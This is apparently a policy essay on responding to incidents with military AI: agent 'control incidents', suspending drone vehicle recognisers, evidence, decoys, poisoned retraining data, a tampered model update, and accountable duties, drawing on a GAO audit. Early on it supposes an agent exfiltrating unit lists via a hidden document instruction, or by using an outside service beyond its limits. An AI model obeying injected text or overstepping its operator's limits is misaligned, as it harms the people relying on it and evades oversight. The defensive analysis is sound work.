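
On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. The NSA also calls the guidance "particularly crucial" for people who protect national security systems, among others.

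The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set. According to the National Law Review, an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The agencies therefore do not regard behaviour caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor as primarily a control incident.

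Suppose a headquarters uses an agent to sort captured documents, and the agent emails a list of friendly units to an outside address. If it was following an instruction hidden in a document, an enemy has attacked the system. The report should go to the cyber defenders, and a supplier may also have a legal duty to tell CISA or the police. If there was no hidden instruction and the agent used an outside sorting service to finish quickly, it departed from its task, and the agencies invite a voluntary report to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

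Both cases begin with the same unexplained email. To know whom to call, the duty officer would have to find the hidden line or be sure there wasn't one. If she guessed wrong, the first office could rightly send her to the other, and the agent would keep its access to the mail server in the meantime. The NSA's press release makes a wrong guess more likely because it describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent" and leaves out the exception for adversaries. Someone who read only the release would count prompt injection as a control incident.

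Engineers need the distinction because they would screen documents after an injection, but restrict or retrain the agent after a departure. It is a bad way to decide who receives the first report, though. The duty officer should send the same report to both offices and let them decide later which one leads.

The canvas launcher fits neither category. Fooling the drone's recogniser is not a control incident, because the recogniser marks pictures but takes no actions. Nobody broke into a network either.

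### Who can stop the system

Several people can stop the drones because of jobs they already hold.

| Who | What they can stop | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| Unit commander | Her own unit's drones, immediately | She needs them tonight, and may not know that other units have the same problem |
| Programme office | The faulty model version, on all the drones it maintains | It is far from the fighting and may want proof first |
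| Authorising official | The system's permission to operate | She answers for security and not for the model's performance |
| Supplier | A closed model on its own servers | The contract may forbid it |
| Allied army | Its own use of the model or its reports | Nobody may have told it |

Public American rules don't appear to specify how much evidence obliges any of these people to act. Britain's rules require a halt when a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, but don't specify who orders it.

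Section 1501 would add some central authority. For cases above the local level, the Secretary, through an official he chose, would coordinate whatever response he thought appropriate, which could include "deployment restrictions". For department-wide cases, he would also have to require a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in it were in place "before continued operational use". This comes close to a power to suspend, but a programme office could argue that the requirement governs a system's return to service and doesn't require anyone to stop using it. The print also makes no exception for combat. An official who knew that a department-wide label might ground every drone during a battle would have a strong reason to choose the programme-level label, which carries no such condition.

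### Suspending in combat or leaving the system on

If the commander grounds the drones, real launchers will go unseen and can fire on the army's troops. Keeping the drones in use does no harm if the mistake was a fluke, but great harm if the enemy has found a reliable way to fool the software. The commander can usually also keep them flying but forbid anyone to fire on a target the software identifies unless a second source confirms it.

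The figures below are invented. They rate each choice in arbitrary units of harm.

| Choice | Harm if the mistake was a fluke | Harm if the enemy is deceiving the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 10 |
| Require a second source before firing | 1 | 2 |
| Ground the drones | 4 | 4 |

If $q$ is the chance that the enemy caused the mistake, the expected harm is $10q$ for carrying on, $1 + q$ for the second source and 4 for grounding. The second source is better than carrying on when $q$ exceeds about 11%. Grounding is never best, because the expected harm for the second source is at most 2.

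The answer changes if the trick could make the crew fire on its own side or on civilians. Suppose that, during a real attack, carrying on would do 50 units of harm and requiring a second source would do 10. The commander should then demand a second source once the chance of an attack reaches 2.4%, and ground the drones once it passes 33%. A single monitor alert with an 8% chance of being real would justify a second source in this case but not in the first. If troops were under such heavy rocket fire that grounding the drones did 20 units of harm, requiring a second source would again be better than grounding at any level of suspicion.

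A commander can't measure $q$ this precisely, but the comparison still supports restricting a system early and grounding it rarely, provided a second source is available. Without one, the rule against firing stops all strikes, which may be nearly as harmful as grounding the drones.

Responders can also suspend far more than they need to. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that this may happen when they can't see how far an incident extends. If the army grounded its whole fleet after every strange detection, an enemy could keep it out of the air with a few cheap, obvious decoys. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that attackers who poison data only to fool a targeting system may also cause civilian harm and escalation.

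Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without stopping essential work, and what they would lose by doing nothing. For the drone, isolation could be as simple as a switch that turns off the software's marks and leaves the live video running.

### Keeping the evidence

Evidence can be lost as soon as somebody tries to fix the system or use it again. An engineer who retrains the recogniser may overwrite the version that failed, and a drone that flies again may record over the pictures from its last flight.

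For agents, the October practices list what to keep, including the model's parameters, earlier saved versions, network logs, and actions that the controls rejected, according to the National Law Review. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. For the drone, the equivalent would be the original frames from every camera, without the software's marks, along with the exact model file and the canvas.

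No single office has all of this evidence. The unit has the pictures and perhaps the canvas, the programme office has the model, and the supplier may have the only copy of the training images. The commander can order her own unit, but not the supplier, to keep everything. Section 1501 would require a mechanism for "timely access" to logs, system data and model information. Until such a law passes, access depends on the contract.

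The National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct their investigations where appropriate, to keep the findings privileged, meaning protected from disclosure in court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could leave the army without the supplier's account of how a backdoor got into the recogniser. The programme office should make the contract require the supplier to hand over technical findings.

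### Establishing the cause

Investigators can rule out many explanations with a few simple checks.

| Check | Finding | What it suggests | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the drone's model file with the approved copy | The files differ | Tampering or a bad update | Maintainers |
| Run the saved picture through the approved copy | It gives the right answer | A fault or tampering on the drone | Maintainers |
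| Cover an odd marking in the picture and run it again | The wrong answer disappears | The marking contributed to the error | Maintainers |
| Search the training images for the marking | It appears with wrong labels | A backdoor or careless labelling | Supplier, or the army if it has the images |
| Examine the object on the ground | It has a frame, a painted missile and a heater | A deliberate decoy | Intelligence staff |

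These checks are better at showing what caused the model's errors than whether the enemy intended them. Suppose the drone wrongly marks ten trucks as launchers in a week. Six of them have a white stripe, though only one truck in twenty in the area does. If stripes had nothing to do with the errors, six or more striped trucks would appear among the ten about three times in a million. The stripe, or something that goes with it, almost certainly contributes to the errors. But the striped trucks may all be long flatbeds, which the recogniser has always confused with launchers, and their drivers may not know the recogniser exists. To show intent, the intelligence staff would need further evidence, such as stripes that appeared only after the enemy captured a drone.

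The public American rules don't clearly put anyone in charge of this work. The programme office has the most engineers, but it would be investigating its own purchase, and the supplier has even more reason to blame something other than its product, such as the weather. The October practices partly address this problem for agents by having people verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family. An outside investigator should make the final decision about the drone too, and should be free to report that the cause is unknown. Others may want a firmer answer, but one without evidence could be dangerous if it blames a foreign state.

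### When a government blames the wrong state

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines that danger. RAND Europe carried out the study for the British foreign ministry and published it on 29 September. It concerns strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines this as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

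RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* analyses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on military AI might affect relations between states. It finds that governments may struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to work out who was responsible, and that this creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. Attribution becomes even harder as the tools spread to non-state groups.

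Even before any attack, British defence can lose credibility with allies and enemies if they believe that British AI systems are easy to fool. Researchers also warn that conventional and nuclear forces may share command and communications systems, so someone who attacks a conventional system could accidentally disrupt a nuclear one. They think adversarial attacks may generally favour the attacker over the defender.

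Five scenarios can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is. The Atlantic Council, using its own scenarios, was somewhat less alarmed. It expects escalation to depend on effects on the ground, whether or not AI was involved, but accepts that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception. The two studies are compatible, because a government that loses a ship will react to the loss but may choose whom to punish based on a hurried investigation of a failed model.

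Four of RAND's six recommendations bear directly on incident response. Governments should review significant incidents afterwards, share information with allies about threats and problems of attribution, prepare fallbacks and recovery plans, and agree on red lines and ways of communicating with adversaries. The other two are to build expertise beyond technical specialists and to raise the subject in international forums. RAND addresses governments as a whole, so each must still decide whether its defence ministry, foreign ministry or intelligence service will contact an adversary.

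### Warning other users and restoring service

The programme office knows which units have its drone, so it is the natural body to warn them. It may not know that the supplier has sold the same recogniser to the navy or to an ally. The Section 1501 official could send alerts across the department, but the print doesn't mention allies. For agents, the October practices recommend telling everyone whose systems were compromised in an incident, including those who were not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their investigators.

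A first warning can go out before anyone knows the cause. "The recogniser has marked canvas as a launcher, so check before firing" is useful even if the canvas turns out to be a farmer's and not a decoy. The warning should go over secure channels, because the enemy would like to know that its decoy worked, and the commander may want the enemy to keep using the decoy.

Before restarting an agent, the October practices call for rebuilding it from verified copies, testing the monitors and shutdown controls, and replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Whoever approves the restart should record the reasons and the remaining risk. Most of this applies easily to the drone. But the engineers know the replay will include the original canvas, so they may have trained the recogniser to reject only that picture. The red team should test it on new canvases before the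 commander drops the rule about a second source.

Lifting the restrictions may require two signatures, as with the original approval. The authorising official would sign for the cybersecurity risk and the system owner for the risk from decoys.

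## How to write a duty to detect deception and check that it is carried out

Two people can sign a drone back into service without either of them agreeing to look for the next decoy. Someone has to write that duty down, and official wording is often a poor model. A 2021 Pentagon memo made the Chief Digital and AI Officer the "senior official responsible for strengthening and integrating data, artificial intelligence, and digital solutions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. That wording may be enough to set up an office, but nobody could check the office's files for a given week and tell whether the officer had done the job.

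A duty to detect deception should be written so that an outsider with the records can tell whether its holder carried it out on a given day.

### The parts of a usable duty

A drafter needs to settle nine things. The examples are for a brigade whose drones recognise vehicles.

| Part | Vague wording | Usable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Relevant staff" | The brigade intelligence officer, or her named deputy |
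| System and data | "AI capabilities" | The vehicle recogniser, its live video and the pictures saved for retraining |
| Kinds of deception | "Threats" | Decoys, painted patterns, poisoned pictures and any other attempt to mislead the software or its users |
| Means | "Appropriate measures" | A reviewer compares each flagged picture with a second source |
| Measured standard | "Effectively" | Each reviewer catches at least 16 of 20 planted decoys a month |
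| Time limit | "Promptly" | Before anyone fires, and otherwise within 24 hours |
| Power to act | "Raise concerns" | She can hold a target until a second source confirms it |
| Staff | "Within existing resources" | Two trained reviewers who have no other job |
| Record | "Maintain awareness" | A log of each picture, decision, time and reviewer |

The standard is the hardest part to write. An order to "detect all enemy deception" sounds strict, but nobody can check it, because the brigade never learns about many of the decoys it missed. A supervisor can count how many planted decoys the reviewers catch, though, if she plants enough of them. If a reviewer catches each planted decoy with probability $p$, her chance of catching at least 16 of 20 is

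$$\sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A good reviewer who catches 90% of decoys passes about 96% of the time, and a poor one who catches 60% passes about 5% of the time. With only five decoys and a pass mark of four, the good reviewer passes 92% of the time, but the poor one passes about one month in three. A commander who plants fewer decoys to save effort may therefore keep a reviewer who misses 40% of them.

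The score applies only to the kinds of decoy the supervisor planted. She should add new kinds whenever a red team or another unit finds one, or the reviewers will get good at spotting only the old ones.

Drafters tend to leave out staff and the authority to act, because providing either takes something from someone else. If the commander can't spare two reviewers, she can lower the standard in writing or take fewer targets from the software. Either is better than keeping a standard that nobody has time to meet.

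### Rewriting a sentence from the Pentagon's plan

Under the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, the services and agencies "will identify the resources and appropriate personnel, expertise, and experience" to carry out their share of the work. The quotation is from a summary of the plan in *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026. An army official could comply by listing the people she would like to have. The requirement has no deadline and no consequence if she never gets them.

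Here is the same idea rewritten for a single task, with invented details:

> By 31 March 2027 the Army's Responsible AI lead will place two trained reviewers, with no other job, in every brigade that flies a drone with vehicle-recognition software. The lead will pay for them from a named budget line, may move them between brigades, and will fill any vacancy within 14 days. The reviewers will compare the software's marks with the original video and a second source to look for decoys, painted patterns and any other attempt to mislead the software or its users. Each month, each reviewer must catch at least 16 of 20 planted decoys. If a brigade has no trained reviewer for 24 hours, the lead will tell its commander, who must then forbid firing on the software's marks alone. The lead will keep weekly rosters and monthly test results for five years.

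The post of Responsible AI lead already exists, at least in name. Officials told GAO that appointing or hiring these leads was one of the first tasks the services and agencies completed. But a lead who advises on policy probably doesn't control any army positions or budget lines, so the army would have to hand some over or give the duty to a general who has them. Drafters of the new sentence can't avoid that argument, as they could with the original.

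### An invented brigade and its duties

This example and its numbers are invented. A brigade flies 12 of the army's drones. Their recogniser marks launchers, tanks, trucks and civilian cars on the video about 2,000 times a day. Each day, a monitor flags 36 of these marks as suspicious, and the artillery asks to fire on another 30. A reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag and ten to check a target, so the work takes eight hours a day, or 56 a week. Two reviewers who each work 40 hours a week have 24 hours left between them for training, leave and sickness.

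The programme office retrains the recogniser every three months, partly on pictures from the brigade's own flights. The supplier then delivers the new version.

| Accountable holder | Duty | Standard and time limit | Power to act | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Decide whether anyone may fire on the software's marks | Within 30 minutes of a report of deception | Restrict or ground the brigade's drones | Signed decisions |
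| Operator on shift | Report marks that don't fit the video | Within 10 minutes, with the frames saved | Withhold a mark from the artillery | Frames and reports |
| Intelligence officer | Check flagged marks and proposed targets for deception | Targets before firing, flags within 24 hours, 16 of 20 planted decoys caught | Hold a target until a second source confirms it | Review log and scores |
| Head of cyber defence | Find unauthorised changes to the model and stored pictures | Compare each drone's file with the approved copy daily, and report a difference within an hour | Disconnect a drone or server | Daily results |
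| System owner | Repair a model that an enemy can fool, and warn its other users | Warning within 4 hours, repair plan within 7 days | Withdraw a version from every unit | Warnings and version history |
| Head of the independent test team | Attack each new version before release | Try every kind of attack on the current list | Refuse to pass a version | Test report |
| Supplier's project director | Document the pictures the supplier provides, and report weaknesses | Documents with each delivery, weaknesses within 24 hours, for as long as the army uses the model | Stop delivery of a faulty version | Data record and notices |

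Other people can help with any of these duties, but only the person who holds a duty is accountable for it. Army orders don't bind the supplier's director, so she is accountable under the contract, and the programme office has to write her duty into it before signing.

### Painted decoys

One night the enemy puts six canvas tanks in a valley, and the recognition software marks all six as tanks. An operator notices that none of them has left tracks in the mud, saves the frames and reports them eight minutes later. The intelligence officer puts the targets on hold while a reviewer looks for fuel trucks and radio traffic, and finds neither. The commander then forbids anyone to fire on targets the software marks in that valley unless a second source confirms them.

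Everyone has followed the table, but ten kilometres away the enemy has painted eight real tanks with a pattern that makes the recogniser ignore them. The software produces no marks there, so the monitor has nothing to flag and the reviewers have nothing to check. The brigade's duties cover vehicles that the software reports wrongly but not those it misses.

A reviewer who watches some of the unmarked video to correct for this will almost certainly miss the painted tanks if they appear only once, for a few minutes. The drones record 60 hours of video a day, and with one hour to spare she can watch only a sixtieth of it.

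A reviewer has a much better chance of finding vehicles the software missed if she starts from other sources. The intelligence officer's duty should require a reviewer to watch the video of any place where a patrol or an ally reports vehicles, or a radio intercept indicates them, but the software has marked none. If this takes an hour a day, the weekly load rises from 56 hours to 63, which two reviewers can still manage. The operator's duty should also cover any vehicle that she can see but the software has missed.

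### Poisoned retraining data

For three months, the enemy hangs orange tarpaulins over the tubes of its rocket launchers whenever a drone is overhead. The drones photograph the covered launchers 300 times. The contractor's labellers mistake the launchers for trucks and label them "truck", and the programme office adds the pictures to the training set. When the recogniser is retrained, it learns to associate orange tarpaulins with trucks. The enemy then moves the tarpaulins to the cabs, leaving the tubes in plain view, and the recogniser still reports trucks.

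Again, nobody has neglected a duty, because nobody is responsible for data that the army gathers in the field. The head of cyber defence looks for unauthorised changes, but these pictures arrived by the authorised route. The supplier's director is responsible for pictures that the supplier provided, but the brigade's own drones took these. The testers attacked the new version with every decoy on their list and had no reason to try an orange tarpaulin.

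Using what the brigade later learns about the places in the pictures would help more than adding a second labeller, who would see the same covered lorry and make the same mistake. The system owner should be accountable for every picture used in retraining, whoever took it, and should record its date, place, drone and labeller. He should wait 30 days before using a new picture. The intelligence officer should tell him within 24 hours of finding a deception, so he can remove pictures taken at the same place.

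The test team can look for the same trick without knowing about it in advance. Its members can list objects and markings that are common in the new pictures but rare in the old ones. Orange tarpaulins would probably be near the top of that list. The team can then add each item to pictures of known launchers and see whether the recogniser changes its answer.

If the enemy brings in a new type of launcher, the wait means the recogniser will learn to recognise it a month later than it could have. When a patrol has confirmed on the ground what a picture shows, the system owner can shorten the wait for that picture.

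### An altered model update

The test team attacks version 9 on Monday and passes it. On Thursday the supplier prepares version 9.1 to fix a small display fault. An intruder on the supplier's network alters the model in the new file so that it ignores any vehicle with a yellow triangle on its roof. The supplier's engineers don't know this, so they sign the file and send it out, and the system owner makes it the approved copy. Every morning the brigade's cyber defenders compare the file on each drone with the approved copy, and the two match because both contain the alteration.

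The table requires the test team to attack each new version, but the supplier and the system owner considered 9.1 a correction to version 9 rather than a new version. No one was responsible for making sure that the brigade installed the file the testers had attacked.

To close this gap, the testers can calculate a cryptographic hash of each file they pass, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They should send the hash directly to the head of cyber defence, who should block any file whose hash doesn't match one they sent, however small the supplier believes the change to be. If the commander needs an urgent repair before the testers can finish, the order could let her accept an untested file for 72 hours, provided that nobody fires on a target it marks without a second source.

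A matching code proves only that the brigade has the file the testers attacked. If the intruder had altered version 9 before Monday, the testers might have passed the altered model because they never tried a yellow triangle.

With the corrections added, the intelligence officer's duty might read:

> The brigade intelligence officer, or her deputy when she is absent, is accountable for detecting attempts to deceive the vehicle recogniser on the brigade's drones or the people who use it. These include decoys, patterns that hide real vehicles, and scenes staged to corrupt the pictures used for retraining. Her reviewers will check every target before anyone fires on it, every flagged mark within 24 hours, and the video of any place where another source reports vehicles and the software has marked none. Each reviewer must catch at least 16 of 20 planted decoys a month. She may hold any target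 until a second source confirms it. She will report suspected deception to the commander within 10 minutes and to the system owner within 24 hours. The commander will give her two full-time reviewers and take fewer targets from the software while either post is vacant. She will log each picture, source, decision, time and reviewer, and keep the log for five years.

### What the GAO audit examined

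Real assignments of responsibility are messier than the brigade's. The GAO audit gives a rare public view of them, but it is only partly relevant to adversarial robustness because its subject is responsible AI, the department's general approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A project could follow all the department's guidance on responsible AI without ever being tested against a decoy, or ignore the guidance and still be tested thoroughly against attacks under separate security rules.

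The guidance rests on six tenets from a May 2021 memo by the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The tenet on warfighter trust comes closest to a duty to detect deception, because it covers training, testing and real-time monitoring. The governance tenet covers oversight and clear accountability, and the product and acquisition lifecycle tenet covers managing risk from design onwards. Requirements validation means putting responsible AI into a system's formal requirements. The responsible AI ecosystem tenet covers cooperation with allies, companies and universities, and the AI workforce tenet covers recruiting and training people who can do all this.

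GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected use of AI each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies.

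The ten cases gave GAO a good spread of organisations but not a representative sample of projects. Officials said the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher, so the cases are less than 3% of the total. GAO warned that they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is. They are still relevant to deception because three of the projects involved counter-camouflage or target recognition, according to a photo caption on the website of WXXI News, a public radio station.

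| Subject | What the ten officials answered | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets | Whether separate security requirements covered attack |
| Risk | Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not | Whether any of the risks was enemy deception |
| Monitoring | Seven expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment, and three didn't know | Whether anyone would look for signs of an attack |

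The officials were more positive about oversight. EconoTimes reports that nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Still, a project official at an organisation with an oversight body may not know whether anyone will monitor the system.

### How assignments fail

Suppose the invented brigade's commander holds a weekly meeting on deception, and the intelligence officer, the cyber defenders, the programme office and the supplier all send someone. When an analyst brings up the orange tarpaulins, everyone agrees that they are worrying, but nobody makes a decision. The pictures stay in the training set because each person assumes that someone else will remove them.

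The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council has a similar weakness, since it is a forum for discussion. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the council's long break in 2024 and 2025, and that collaboration would have helped. Bot Mutiny adds that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and that Air Force officials struggled to get working practices from others while building their own governance structure. GAO recommended a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule. This would make another long break less likely, but members would still need someone outside the council with the power to decide.

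In 2022 GAO found that the department had not issued guidance that "clearly defines the roles and responsibilities" of the organisations working on AI, according to Biometric Update's *GAO says US military playing too loose with AI development management*. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one is to state which organisations handle specific duties in AI collaboration. The other is to assign responsibility for identifying the department's AI workforce and set a timeline for doing so.

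An intelligence officer who can hold a target on her own authority is much faster than a committee, but the duty has to be in writing for the artillery to know that she can do it. Defense Secretary Hegseth might object that more written duties mean more bureaucracy. In a January speech, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable, KJZZ reports. That complaint about committees is fair, but it doesn't apply to an officer who can act without one.

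A duty can also have a clear holder who has too few people to do the work. If the brigade loses one of its two reviewers, the other will have 40 hours a week to do 63 hours of checks. She will probably keep up with the targets and let the flags pile up, and after a month nobody will read the flags. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division has a similar problem. In February 2026, only three of its ten posts were filled, and GAO found that the shortage had kept the division from taking further steps it had identified.

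By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were also incomplete. Not all 29 can be blamed on the seven empty posts, because the plan gave many of its tasks to other organisations. But the two figures together suggest that the department assigned a lot of work without making sure that anyone had time to do it.

GAO also recommended addressing the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations in an email. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after the audit came out, which is too soon to judge its progress. It is more concerning that officials didn't expect to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation and that GAO set no completion date. An inspector can check progress after six months by counting the filled posts.

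Other duties stop when the supplier hands over the system. The brigade avoids this by making the supplier's director report weaknesses for as long as the army uses the model. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some projects were at an early stage. "Don't know" may therefore only mean that nobody had decided yet. That is still a bad sign, because a buyer should pay for a monitor and require the supplier's help before delivery.

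Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force response to the survey said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. If the contract doesn't give the Air Force that information, its staff may have little evidence to work with when a model behaves oddly in its second year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covers federal agencies in general, found that companies sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. An agency that buys AI this way may not have written any supplier duty that continues after delivery.

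Finally, the system owner may test his own system. If the brigade's programme office ran the tests, it could leave orange tarpaulins off the list, find no failures and report that the recogniser was ready on time. This could happen without any dishonesty, because people who have worked on a model for two years tend to test it in the ways they have already prepared it for.

The survey has some of this weakness too, because GAO questioned officials involved in building the projects. Four of them said they had identified no operational risks. Any AI that soldiers use in the field carries some risk, so these officials probably had not looked yet or had looked too narrowly, though their projects may be unusually safe. An outside tester would have been better placed to judge the risks.

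The Responsible AI Division's task contains a conflict. Officials told GAO that its job was to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees no real conflict, and told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He is right over the life of a system, because a recogniser that mistakes canvas for tanks isn't effective. But in the week before a deadline, a failed test delays the system, and an office responsible for speeding up adoption has a reason to accept a weak pass. The brigade's testers therefore work outside the programme office and can refuse to pass a version.

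### Records an inspector should ask for

GAO also publishes a general framework for holding agencies to account for their AI. *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (Petersen, 2025) describes it as covering design, development, deployment and monitoring. GAO says the Department of Defense included the framework's principles in its 2023 AI strategy, so an inspector can fairly expect military programmes to keep this kind of evidence, even though the framework isn't specifically about enemy deception. Its four headings (governance, data, performance and monitoring) work well for sorting the records.

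| Heading | Record | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The signed order that names each duty's holder and deputy | The people named are still in post and know that they hold the duty |
| Governance | Staff rosters | The reviewers were at work on dates the inspector picks, and had no other job |
| Governance | The contract and its subcontracts | The supplier's duties continue after delivery and bind the company that labelled the pictures |
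| Data | The origin and label history of the training pictures | Twenty pictures chosen at random lead back to a drone or supplier, a date and a labeller |
| Performance | The test report and the hash of the tested file | The hash matches the file on a drone today, and the report lists the attacks nobody tried |
| Performance | Results for planted decoys | The scores include missed decoys, and the supervisor has added new kinds |
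| Monitoring | The log of alerts and reviews | The times are believable, and each decision cites a second source |
| Monitoring | Changes to the monitor's settings | The intelligence officer approved every reduction in sensitivity and wrote down why |
| Monitoring | Reports of deception and the decisions that followed | The commander decided within the time limit |

The inspector should choose the dates and pictures herself, because a unit that chooses its own examples will pick good ones. She can read a random sample of reviews instead of all of them. If reviewers skipped the second source in one review out of ten, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those. She can also find skipped checks from the times in the log. If a reviewer closed 36 alerts in four minutes, the reviewer spent an average of less than seven seconds on each and can't have done a check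 that normally takes five minutes.

An empty log may mean that the enemy tried nothing that month or that the reviewers missed every attempt. Scores on planted decoys help the inspector tell which, since a reviewer who caught 18 of 20 was probably paying attention. If the brigade planted no decoys, the inspector can't tell, and should say so in her findings.

She can also test the whole chain by putting a canvas tank in a field without telling the operators or reviewers. The commander and the artillery must agree to this first and make sure that nobody fires at the tank. She would then time how long the operator takes to report it, the intelligence officer to hold the target and the system owner to hear about it. Two days later she could check whether the canvas tank is in the retraining folder with the label "tank". The results should go to an official above both the commander and the system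 owner, because either might prefer to blame the other.
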